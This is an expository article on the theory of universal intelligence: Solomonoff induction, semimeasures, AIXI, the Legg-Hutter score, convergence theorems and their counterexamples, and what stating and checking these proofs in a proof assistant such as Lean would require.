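# Machine-checked proofs in the theory of universal intelligence and rational agents

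## What are theories of universal intelligence, and what does it mean to machine-check them?

Theories of universal intelligence are mathematical accounts of how to predict and act in a world when you know almost nothing about it except that a computer program could generate it. Ray Solomonoff published the founding idea in 1964. His method predicts how a sequence continues by considering every program that could have produced the part already seen, and giving short programs more credence than long ones. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended this from prediction to action and named the resulting agent AIXI. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter used the same mathematics to define an intelligence score for any agent. No computer can run AIXI or calculate the score exactly. Researchers treat both as ideals for practical systems to approximate.

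Such an ideal is interesting for the theorems about it, which the literature mostly proves in prose and formulas for human readers. A stricter standard is to write the definitions and proofs in a proof assistant, which is software, such as Lean, HOL4, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), that checks every step. Machine-checking a theorem means stating and proving it in such a system.

### The agent and its environment

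The theory of agents starts from a loop in which an agent sends an action to its environment and the environment sends back a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this with a coin game. In each round the environment tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the agent guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. The agent wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. With fair coins, the best plan is to guess 1 every time, which is right half the time, while 0 and 2 are each right a quarter of the time. If each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, 2 is the best guess. An agent that does not know the bias has to learn it by playing.

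*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines the basic terms. A history is the list of actions and percepts so far. A policy, written π, is a rule that takes any history and returns the next action. An environment, written ν, takes a history and an action and returns a probability for each possible next percept. The only restriction on its form is that percepts may not depend on future actions. Much of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies agents trained by reward, also assumes that the current state contains everything relevant about the past. Universal theories drop that assumption, so the next percept may depend on the whole history.

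Adding up rewards takes more care than one might expect. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that earns 0.9 in every round with one that spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36. After 1,000 it trails by 900 to 936. Which one did better depends on how much the distant future matters, and a discount settles that by giving a reward at step t the weight γ_t. The value of policy π in environment ν is then the expected discounted reward, divided by the total weight so that it stays on the same scale as a single reward:

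$$V_\nu^\pi = \frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\mathbf{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma_t r_t\right], \qquad \Gamma = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma_t .$$

With the common discount γ_t = 0.95^t, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and just over 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away. An agent with this discount plans roughly 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter object that for every fixed horizon some task needs a longer one, so they drop the discount and admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. Leike and Hutter keep a discount whose weights have a finite sum, and bound each reward between 0 and 1.

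Some condition of this kind is unavoidable. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) describes an environment that gives rewards of −1, +1, −1, +1 and so on, whatever the agent does. Without a discount, the running total alternates between −1 and 0, so no agent has a value in that environment. Anyone machine-checking a theorem about value has to choose a convention, and the theorem then holds for that convention.

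### Simplicity, semimeasures and the universal mixture

Preferring simple explanations requires a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program any other computer can run. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A long record of coin flips almost always has high complexity because there are too few short programs to produce every such record. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but only 2^n − 1 programs shorter than n bits. Switching to another universal machine changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other.

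K has a plain version, in which any bit string can be a program, and a prefix version, in which no program can be the beginning of another. The difference matters when each program of ℓ bits has the weight 2^−ℓ. If every bit string counts, the two strings of length 1 have a total weight of 1, the four of length 2 add another 1, and the sum grows without limit. A prefix set such as 0, 10, 110, 1110, … has a total weight of ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, so its weights can serve as probabilities. Legg and Hutter specify a prefix machine. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) defines K in its introductory chapter as a minimum over all binary strings and does not state the prefix condition. Experts supply the condition from context, but it must be written into the definition for a proof assistant to use it.

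The next ingredient is a kind of defective probability. An ordinary probability measure on infinite sequences of bits divides the probability of each string exactly between its two continuations. A semimeasure may lose some on the way:

$$\nu(x) \ge \nu(x0) + \nu(x1).$$

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a small example in which the empty string has probability 1 and every string of n ≥ 1 bits has probability 2^−(n+1). The strings "0" and "1" then have probability 1/4 each, and the missing 1/2 is the probability that no bit ever arrives. The theory has to allow such probability assignments because some programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can filter those programs out in advance.

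It can also only be computable in a weak sense. A function is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate it from below, with estimates that rise towards the true value but come with no bound on the remaining error. For example, no program can compute the function that equals 1 for programs that eventually halt and 0 for programs that run forever. But a program can approximate this function from below by running the input program, reporting 0 while it keeps going, and switching to 1 if it stops.

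The universal mixture combines all of this. It is a weighted sum over every lower semicomputable semimeasure,

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(x),$$

where all the weights are positive and add up to at most 1. The usual choice is w_ν = 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the complexity of ν's number in a list of all the candidates. A toy mixture with just two members shows how it learns. Give the hypothesis "every bit is 1" a weight of ½, and the hypothesis "these are fair coin flips" a weight of ¼. Before any data, the mixture puts the chance of a 1 at 5/6. It gives the string 111 a probability of ½ + ¼ · ⅛ = 17/32, and the string 1111 a probability of ½ + ¼ · 1/16 = 33/64. After three 1s, therefore, the chance of a fourth is 33/34. The mixture also gives every string at least a quarter of the probability that the fair coin gives it. That property, with the matching fraction for each member, is dominance,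 and it is the main ingredient in Solomonoff's theorem that the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities.

Another construction needs no list of hypotheses. It runs a universal machine on random coin flips, which serve as the program, and assigns x the probability that the output begins with x. The machine can add to its output but never erase any of it. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* builds the theory this way. Coin flips are more likely to produce a given short program than a given long one, so the construction favors simplicity without a separate assumption. The resulting distribution is again a mixture over all lower semicomputable semimeasures, but its weights differ from 2^−K(ν), and changing the universal machine can alter them by more than a constant factor. Leike and Hutter describe the two constructions as "equivalent, but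 not necessarily equal". Equivalence is enough for many purposes, but a machine-checked theorem has to be stated for one specific construction.

### AIXI and the Legg-Hutter score

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, starts from an agent that knows the true environment. Under standard decision theory, this agent should follow the policy with the highest value in that environment. To define AIXI, which does not know the true environment, Hutter replaces it with the universal mixture. The mixture now ranges over environments, so it assigns probabilities to percepts given the agent's actions. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture environment.

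Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes out the rule in full for an agent that lives for m steps and has reached step k:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For one complete course of events, from the first step to the last, the innermost sum covers every program q that would output exactly its percepts in response to its actions on the universal machine U. Each program contributes 2 to the minus its length. Because the course includes everything that has already happened, a program that would not have produced the past percepts contributes nothing, and AIXI learns only by excluding programs in this way. The square bracket multiplies this sum by the reward still to come. The formula then works backwards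 from the end of the agent's life, averaging over the last percept, choosing the best last action, averaging over the percept before that, and so on to the present. The maxima and sums must alternate because the agent will have seen the earlier percepts by the time it picks its later actions. If all the maxima were on the outside, the agent would commit now to a fixed list of actions.

Suppose one step remains and only two programs are consistent with the past. One is 3 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for "left" and 0 for "right". The other is 5 bits long and gives the reverse. "Left" scores 1/8 and "right" scores 1/32, so AIXI goes left. If more steps remained, a reward of 0 for that move would rule out the 3-bit program, and AIXI would then choose using only the 5-bit program.

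Once one has fixed the finite sets of actions and percepts, the machine U and the lifetime m, the formula determines what AIXI does except when two actions tie. Hutter states that the formula determines this completely and uniquely, but Leike and Hutter point out that the definition allows either action in a tie. A footnote in Hutter's 2003 paper suggests taking the alphabetically first option. Leike and Hutter also rely on an earlier theorem for the claim that an optimal policy exists, and that theorem requires a discount with a finite sum, bounded rewards, and finite sets of actions and percepts.

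Definitions of AIXI also differ, less visibly, in how they treat programs that stop producing output. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states the nested formula only for environments that are true probability measures, and a two-step example shows why. If a program gives a reward of 1 at the first step and then outputs nothing more, it adds nothing to the nested formula, because it never completes a two-step course of events. Leike and Hutter's definition of value would count the 1, because it adds up rewards step by step. Two correct theorems about "AIXI" could therefore be about different agents.

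Leike and Hutter remark that the silence can be read as the end of the environment or the death of the agent, and that their results don't depend on which reading is chosen. Wyeth and Hutter show where the reading begins to matter. In one of their examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one-in-two chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. With weights that halve at each step, always choosing action 1 has value 1 and always choosing action 2 has value 2/3. These values count everything after the end as zero reward. For an agent that pursues something other than a sum of rewards, the theory must specify the value of an interrupted history, which the standard definition does not do.

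The Legg-Hutter score uses the same parts. It takes the value a policy achieves in each environment and adds these values up, weighted by simplicity:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu V_\nu^\pi = V_\xi^\pi .$$

The second equality holds because expected reward in a weighted blend of environments is the weighted blend of the expected rewards. A policy's score is therefore its value under the universal mixture, and AIXI gets the top score by construction. Legg and Hutter's original version sums only over computable environments with bounded total reward. Leike and Hutter extend the sum to all lower semicomputable environments and use a discount. In Legg and Hutter's examples, the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led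 to reward scores higher. Both the score and which agent ranks highest depend on the choice of universal machine, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) repeats the older objection that neither AIXI nor the score is computable.

### One small theorem in a proof assistant

A theorem far simpler than anything above is enough to show how a proof assistant works. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a slide talk by that system's chief architect, uses the fact that the square of an odd number is odd. The first thing to write is a definition:

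`def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1`

In words, a natural number n is odd if there is some k for which n equals 2k + 1. `Prop` marks this as a statement, something one can prove or refute. Next comes the theorem, which says that if n is odd, so is n times n:

`theorem square_of_odd_is_odd : odd n → odd (n * n)`

The proof has to write the square as twice a whole number plus one. Since n = 2k + 1, the square is 4k² + 4k + 1, which is 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, so the whole number is 2k² + 2k. In Lean, the user writes this argument as a few commands called tactics. One gets k from the assumption that n is odd, another supplies the number 2k² + 2k, and the last leaves the routine algebra to an automatic procedure.

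The tactics can be arbitrarily elaborate because nobody has to trust them. They produce a fully explicit proof, which a small program called the kernel checks and then accepts or rejects. De Moura demonstrates this with the claim that 3 is odd, meaning that 3 = 2k + 1 for some k. The kernel accepts a proof that uses k = 1 but rejects one that uses k = 2, because 2 · 2 + 1 is 5. Lean has several independent kernels, so checking a proof with more than one may reveal a bug in one of them.

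Every proof rests on some axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Three are standard. One treats logically equivalent statements as equal, another allows an element to be chosen from any non-empty collection, and the third governs the merging of elements to be treated as the same. Users can add their own axioms, at the risk of making false statements provable. *Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's manual, gives an example in which one line declares a false statement as an axiom and the next uses it to prove that 2 = 5. The kernel accepts the proof because the conclusion follows from the axiom.

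The word `sorry` is a milder version of the same thing. It stands in for a proof that the author has not written yet, so that work on the rest can continue, and Lean treats it as an axiom that proves anything. A finished development contains none. The Lean reference manual warns that the editor's mark of success, a blue double tick, appears beside a theorem even if a lemma it depends on still contains a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` exposes such gaps by listing every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. For proofs from untrusted sources, including AI-written proofs that no person has reviewed, the manual recommends a stronger tool that compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement and can check the proof with several kernels.

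### Mathematical theories that no machine has checked

Hutter calls AIXI "completely formal", which is fair in the usual mathematical sense, since the action rule is an explicit formula. But ordinary mathematical writing omits many details that a machine-checked proof must include. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* treats a function as computable if an algorithm for it exists in the intuitive sense, and appeals to the Church-Turing thesis, the principle that every reasonable model of computation captures the same functions. This is standard practice in mathematics, but a proof assistant requires a precise definition of "algorithm", so somebody has to choose a concrete model of computation and prove things about it. The same introduction also relies on the fact that a computable procedure can list all machines of the non-erasing kind. It reports that Li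 and Vitányi, in the field's standard textbook, say this is "clearly" possible and give no proof.

In 2025, a quarter of a century after AIXI appeared, Wyeth and Hutter observed that the semimeasures in the literature assign numbers only to events of the form "the sequence begins with x". They knew of no published theory extending them to more general events, beyond conjectures and suggestions in a recent textbook. Their repair adds finite sequences as possible outcomes and assigns them the lost probability, after which a standard extension theorem applies. They call the proof routine, and it probably is, but the field had gone decades without it, which suggests how much can be missing from a theory that looks complete on paper. Machine-checking one part of a theory also leaves the rest unchecked. Catt's thesis verifies many properties of Kolmogorov complexity (K) in HOL4, but those results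 do not by themselves establish anything about an agent that uses K.

According to Lean's manual, the system can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that it is the statement they intended. Suppose the definition used in the theorem about odd numbers had left out the "+ 1", so that `odd n` meant n = 2k for some k. The theorem would still be true, because the square of an even number is even, and the kernel would accept it with a slightly different proof. Lean would then certify a theorem called `square_of_odd_is_odd` that is about even numbers, because the name plays no part in the check. De Moura leaves it to human readers to judge whether a statement is the intended one.

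A check therefore shows that a conclusion follows from the stated definitions and hypotheses. It does not show that the definitions capture what people mean by "intelligence" or "environment", or that the hypotheses hold of anything real. Legg and Hutter defend their restriction to computable environments partly on the ground that there is no evidence that a computer could not simulate the physical universe. A kernel would accept a theorem about computable environments whether or not such a simulation is possible.

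## What do the theories prove about prediction?

Solomonoff proved the central theorem about universal prediction in 1978. Suppose a computable source generates an infinite sequence of bits, and a predictor with no prior information about the source uses the universal mixture to give a probability for each next bit. The predictor's probabilities then converge to the true ones, and its expected total error is finite.

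To put this in symbols, let μ(x) be the probability that the source's sequence begins with x, and let ξ(x) be the probability that the mixture gives to the same event. Division turns both into predictions. After x, the true chance of a 1 is μ(1|x) = μ(x1)/μ(x), and the mixture's estimate of it is ξ(1|x) = ξ(x1)/ξ(x). Write x_{<t} for the bits before step t, and **E** for the average over the sequences that the source generates. The theorem is then

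$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}\Big[\big(\xi(1|x_{<t})-\mu(1|x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu).$$

The right-hand side depends on the complexity of the source but not on the number of predictions.

### A mixture small enough to compute by hand

A similar bound holds for any mixture that gives the true source a positive weight, so three hypotheses are enough to illustrate the theorem. Suppose the data are 1, 0, 1, 1.

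| Hypothesis | Starting weight | Probability of 101 | Weight after 101 | Weight after 1011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits alternate, starting with 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.719 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.180 | 0.542 |
| Coin with a 3/4 chance of 1 | 1/4 | 9/64 | 0.101 | 0.458 |

Each hypothesis's new weight is its starting weight times the probability it gave to the data, divided by the total of these products. After 101, the products are 64/256, 16/256 and 9/256, which add up to 89/256, so the alternating hypothesis has a weight of 64/89. The mixture's next prediction is the weighted average of the three hypotheses' predictions. The probability of another 1 is only 0.166, because the alternating hypothesis has the most weight and gives a 1 zero probability. If a 1 does arrive, that hypothesis's weight falls to zero permanently, and the probability that the next bit is 1 rises to 0.614.

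If the biased coin is the true source, the true chance was 0.75, so the estimate of 0.166 was far too low and the squared error at that step is 0.34. For a source with a starting weight of 1/4, the expected total squared error is at most half of ln 4, or 0.69, which is about twice the error at this one step. But the biased coin produces 101 at the start with probability 9/64, so this error adds only 0.048 to the expected total.

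### The proof

Hutter, in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, gives a short version of the proof, which starts from dominance. The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

$$\xi(x)\;\ge\;2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)\quad\text{for every string }x.$$

This step of the proof requires the source to be computable, because an uncomputable source may be missing from the list of hypotheses and would then have no weight.

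The bound also depends on the universal machine, because K(μ) is a program length on that machine. The theorem fixes one machine first and then covers every computable source. If one could choose the machine after seeing the source, a machine with a very short code for μ would make any source look simple. If μ needs 1,000 more bits on another machine, the bound on total squared error goes up by 347. Using the coin-flip construction instead of the weighted sum also raises the bound. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) describes the two as equivalent up to multiplicative constants, and the logarithm of such a constant has to be added to the bound. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) therefore gives the bound with an unspecified constant added to K(μ) ln 2.

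The proof next measures error by relative entropy, the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability and the predicted one:

$$d_t=\sum_{b\in\{0,1\}}\mu(b|x_{<t})\,\ln\frac{\mu(b|x_{<t})}{\xi(b|x_{<t})}.$$

If a fair coin is about to land and the prediction is 0.9 for one side and 0.1 for the other, d_t is 0.51. Relative entropy is convenient because it adds up neatly. The probabilities of successive bits multiply to give the probability of the whole string, so the logarithms of n ratios add up to the logarithm of a single ratio:

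$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{E}[d_t]=\mathbf{E}\left[\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}\right]\le \ln 2^{K(\mu)}=K(\mu)\ln 2.$$

The inequality is dominance again. Since it holds for every n, it also holds for the infinite sum.

To get from relative entropy to squared error, the proof uses an inequality about two numbers p and q between 0 and 1:

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\;\ge\;2(p-q)^2.$$

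Hutter omits the short proof as elementary. Both sides are zero when q = p. The left side minus the right has the derivative (q − p)(1/(q(1 − q)) − 4) with respect to q. Since q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, the second factor is never negative, so the difference falls until q reaches p and rises afterwards. It is therefore never negative. Let p be the true probability of a 1 and q the mixture's estimate. Summing the inequality over all steps and halving gives Solomonoff's bound.

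The universal mixture is only a semimeasure, so its probabilities for 0 and 1 may add up to less than 1. The inequality still holds, because a smaller predicted probability for 0 only makes the relative entropy larger. The source, however, must be a true probability measure. If the source gave each bit a probability of 1/4 and the mixture gave each 1/2, the relative entropy would be −0.35, which cannot bound a squared error because a squared error is never negative. According to Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff’s Mixture*, Solomonoff mixed only proper measures. Leonid Levin later introduced semimeasures so that the mixture would be lower semicomputable.

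Requiring a true measure seems to exclude a universe that ends. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* suggests padding such a universe's sequence to infinite length, but does not check the idea in detail. This works for a single finite sequence but not for every semimeasure, because in some cases the padding should begin only if a certain program never halts, and no algorithm can recognise that in general.

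The last part of the proof establishes convergence with probability one. The sum of squared errors along a sequence has a finite average over all sequences, so it is finite with probability one, and its terms must then shrink to zero. Hutter's text is terser and goes straight from "the expected errors converge to zero" to convergence with probability one, but the first does not by itself imply the second. For example, if a predictor is completely wrong at step t with probability 1/t, independently of all other steps, its expected error goes to zero. But 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so with probability one the predictor is wrong infinitely often. The finite sum rules this out, and a Lean version of the theorem has to use it explicitly.

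*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* calls Solomonoff's result "not strong enough" for convergence with probability one. This criticism is fair for the ratio ξ/μ, which can stay far from 1 when both probabilities are tiny. But the finite sum in Solomonoff's result is enough to prove that the difference between ξ and μ converges to zero with probability one.

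### The bound for a source of 100 bits

A 100-bit program is about as long as twelve characters of ordinary text. For a source of that complexity, the expected total relative entropy is at most 69.3, and the expected total squared error is at most 34.7. Each step at which the prediction is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total squared error, so the expected number of such steps is at most about 3,466, however many predictions the predictor makes.

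Even when the average total error is small, the actual total could be very large in rare cases. Hutter and Muchnik's *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* shows that this is unlikely. It measures error by the squared difference between the square roots of the probabilities, summed over both symbols. The expected total is again at most 69.3, and the chance that the actual total exceeds 69.3 + c is at most e^(−c/2). For example, the chance of a total above 89.3 is less than 1 in 22,000.

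The result is simplest for a source that always generates the same sequence. Dominance then keeps ξ(x) at or above 2^−100 however long x gets. Whenever the predictor predicts the wrong bit, it has given the right one a probability of at most 1/2, so ξ(x) at least halves, which can happen at most 100 times. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* likewise puts the number of errors on the order of the sequence's complexity.

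With a noisy source, even a predictor that knows μ keeps making mistakes. Hutter compares its expected number of errors, E_μ, with the number E_ξ for a predictor that uses a mixture of proper measures:

$$E_\xi-E_\mu\;\le\;H+\sqrt{4E_\mu H+H^2},\qquad H\le K(\mu)\ln 2.$$

Suppose the informed predictor, which knows the source μ, gets 300,000 of a million bits wrong. If μ takes 100 bits to describe, the predictor that doesn't know μ makes at most about 9,190 more errors, an increase of 3 percent. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* finds that the bound on extra errors for Solomonoff's own predictor also grows roughly as the square root of the informed predictor's errors.

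None of these bounds specifies when the errors will occur. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) points out that predictions are occasionally poor at steps whose number has a short description. For a sequence of all zeros, Hutter and Muchnik note that the mixture's probability of a 1 at step n is about 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor. The number 1,048,576 is 2^20 and so has a short description, while most seven-digit numbers do not. The mixture therefore tends to give a 1 a higher probability at that step than at most nearby steps. Such steps become rare. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, the error at step t of a computable sequence is below 1/t for all but a vanishing fraction of steps.

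### Random sequences on which the predictions fail

Hutter explains that one function can converge to every computable source because different sources typically produce different sequences, so the data eventually separate them. Convergence with probability one permits exceptions with a total probability of zero, but does not identify them. It therefore leaves open whether the only exceptions are freak sequences, such as a fair coin landing heads forever.

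Martin-Löf randomness makes "not a freak" precise. A sequence ω is random for μ if some constant c satisfies

$$\xi(\omega_{1:n})\le c\,\mu(\omega_{1:n})\quad\text{for all }n.$$

On a random sequence, no hypothesis in the mixture assigns the data more than a constant multiple of the probability that the true distribution μ assigns. A sequence of zeros is not random for a fair coin, because the probability of n zeros falls as 2^−n under μ but stays above a fixed positive number under the mixture ξ. Random sequences pass every effective statistical test, including the law of large numbers, and the set of all random sequences has probability one under μ.

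Li and Vitányi's textbook presented as a theorem that the predictions converge on all random sequences. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* stated that they converge on the random sequences and no others. The published proof had a gap, and Hutter's *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal a Priori Probability* (2003) asked whether the textbook result was true. Hutter and Muchnik answered in 2004 that it fails for at least some universal mixtures.

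The source is a fair coin, which gives every string of n bits the probability 2^−n. A sequence α is built one bit at a time from any universal mixture ξ. The nth bit is 0 if ξ gives the string extended by 0 a probability of at most 2^−n, and 1 otherwise. If the bit is 1, that extension has a probability below 2^−n, because the two extensions have a total probability of at most 2^−(n−1). So ξ(α_{1:n}) never exceeds 2^−n, and α is random with c = 1.

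No program can compute α, since programs can only approximate ξ from below. But as the estimates of ξ rise, the estimate of α can only move later in dictionary order. Hutter and Muchnik use this to define a hypothesis ν, which spreads probability evenly over everything before α in dictionary order and gives none to anything after it. A program can approximate ν from below, because a string that comes before the current estimate of α also comes before every later estimate. Wherever α has a 0, changing it to a 1 would give a sequence that comes after α, so ν predicts the 0 with certainty. If the 0 is followed by a 1, ν also gives α up to that point at least half the probability that ξ does, so ν still has a strong influence in a mixture with ξ.

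The new mixture is eight-ninths ν and one-ninth ξ. It is still universal, because dividing ξ by nine only makes the dominance constants smaller. At every 0 followed by a 1, it gives the 0 a probability of at least 2/3, while the true probability is 1/2. In a random sequence the pattern 01 starts at about a quarter of all steps, so the predictions on α do not converge to the true probability.

This does not contradict Solomonoff's theorem. A fair coin produces any particular infinite sequence with probability zero, so α contributes nothing to an average over all sequences, even though the squared errors along it add up to infinity. The random sequences and the sequences on which the predictions converge both have probability one, but neither set has to contain the other. Hutter and Muchnik also show that every universal mixture converges on some sequences that are not random, so the claim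 that the predictions converge on precisely the random sequences was wrong in both directions.

In *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, Hutter and Muchnik (2007) give a second proof in which an arbitrarily small admixture can prevent convergence, but it does not establish whether the original mixture or the altered one fails. Lattimore and Hutter then proved that every universal mixture fails to converge on some Martin-Löf random sequence. The easier of their two proofs relies on lost probability. They define a hypothesis that copies the mixture ξ along the sequence α but gives a 1 no probability wherever α has a 0. Because this hypothesis assigns α the same probability as ξ does, its weight in the mixture never falls. At every 0 in α, the missing probability keeps the sum of the mixture's estimates for 0 and 1 below 1 by at least a fixed amount, so they cannot both approach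 1/2. Proving that the estimate for the bit that actually comes next also fails to converge takes a much longer argument.

*Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) extends Hutter and Muchnik's result, and the easier of Lattimore and Hutter's results, from the fair coin to any computable source whose probabilities for the next bit stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. Saarinen calls this an "additional blow" to the idea that Solomonoff's predictor is a gold standard for learning. It weakens claims about every individual random sequence, but the exceptions still have probability zero, so the guarantee for a computable source is as good as before. The exceptions are also hard to construct. Lattimore and Hutter note that α is computable only with access to the halting problem, and they cite Kenshi Miyabe's result that every universal semimeasure converges on sequences that remain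 random even for tests with such access.

A predictor can converge on every Martin-Löf random sequence if it need not be universal. Hutter and Muchnik construct one, a lower semicomputable semimeasure called W. It mixes only proper measures and semimeasures that are nearly normalised up to some length and zero beyond it, so it does not dominate all other lower semicomputable semimeasures. They could not establish how fast W converges on individual sequences. Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a universal semimeasure that is not a mixture could converge on every Martin-Löf random sequence.

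## What do the theories prove about agents that act?

A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so the data eventually expose a wrong belief about the source. An agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, so it can hold a wrong belief about other actions forever. Most of the theorems about AIXI, favorable and unfavorable, follow from this difference.

### Properties that AIXI has by definition

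AIXI is Bayes-optimal, which means that no policy has a higher value under the universal mixture ξ. It also has the highest Legg-Hutter score. Both results hold by construction, and neither shows how well AIXI does in its actual environment.

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis on agents of this kind, proves something more informative. Write V_ν^π(h) for the value of following policy π in environment ν from the end of history h onwards, and h_t for the history after t steps. If π acts in a computable environment μ, then with probability one

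$$V_\xi^\pi(h_t)-V_\mu^\pi(h_t)\to 0.$$

Like Solomonoff's proof, this one starts from dominance, here applied to the histories that π can produce. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that the mixture's predictions about the whole future converge to the true ones. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the values converge too.

AIXI therefore learns what its own policy is worth. But if it always turns left, it may never learn what turning right is worth.

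Hutter also proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every environment has a positive weight in the mixture, so such a policy would have a higher weighted total than AIXI, which is impossible. But Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments, so the property does not distinguish AIXI from other policies there.

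Suppose that policy B beats policy A in this sense. The two must choose different actions after some history that both can reach. An environment can replay the percepts of that history and then give a reward of 1 forever if the next action is A's, and 0 forever otherwise. B does worse than A in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if neither policy is, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action. A policy that always takes the same action is therefore Pareto optimal, so the theorem about AIXI, though correct, gives no reason to prefer AIXI to that policy.

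### When a Bayesian agent converges to the best value

Hutter's self-optimising theorem is a better recommendation, but it needs a smaller class of environments. Let V*_ν be the best value that any policy can achieve in ν. Suppose there are policies π_1, π_2, … whose values approach V*_ν in every environment ν of the class. Then the value of the Bayes-optimal policy, marked B here, approaches V*_μ in the true environment μ. The proof fits on one line:

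$$w_\mu(h)\big(V_\mu^*-V_\mu^{B}\big)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w_\nu(h)\big(V_\nu^*-V_\nu^{B}\big)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w_\nu(h)\big(V_\nu^*-V_\nu^{\pi_t}\big).$$

Here w_ν(h) is the weight of ν after history h, and all values start from h. The first step adds terms that are never negative. The second step holds because B maximises the weighted value, so replacing B with π_t cannot reduce the total shortfall. The right-hand side goes to zero by assumption. With probability one the weight of the true environment μ does not go to zero, so the shortfall in μ must go to zero.

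Leike describes the theorem as a source of great confusion, because Hutter's statement of it is not explicit about where the histories come from. The condition that all the policies π_t do well and the theorem's conclusion both concern a single history, the one that some policy π generates in μ. If π explores well and B only observes, the theorem guarantees that B would act well if it took over from there. It guarantees nothing about B acting alone unless B's own histories meet the condition. A machine-checked version would have to state which policy generates the histories.

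The condition does hold for ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states, provided the agent's effective horizon grows over time. In such an environment, the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can always get back to any state it has left. The effective horizon is the number of steps that contain all but a small fraction of the remaining discount weight. With the discount 0.95^t, the next 59 steps always contain 95 percent of it. With the discount 1/t², half of it lies in roughly the next t steps, so the horizon keeps growing. An agent with a growing horizon can explore everything again and lose only a vanishing share of the value. With a fixed horizon, the share lost does not vanish, and a bad prior can then trap a Bayesian agent even in these environments.

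### How a dogmatic prior controls AIXI

The prior that does this is easy to build. Choose any computable policy π, such as "do nothing". Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the universal mixture ξ for as long as the agent follows π, and pays 0 forever after the first deviation. They then form a new mixture,

$$\xi'=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

This is still a universal mixture, because ξ keeps a positive weight in it.

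If ε = 0.01 and doing nothing is worth 0.02 under ξ, then it is also worth 0.02 under ξ′, because ν and ξ agree about an agent that does nothing. Any other action is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ. Since ξ has only 0.01/1.01 of the total weight, any other action is worth at most about 0.0099 under ξ′. AIXI therefore does nothing, even if acting would earn nearly the maximum reward under ξ alone. Experience cannot correct the prior, because ν and ξ give the same probability to everything an idle agent sees, so their relative weights never change. The theorem guarantees that AIXI follows π as long as the expected value of π stays above ε.

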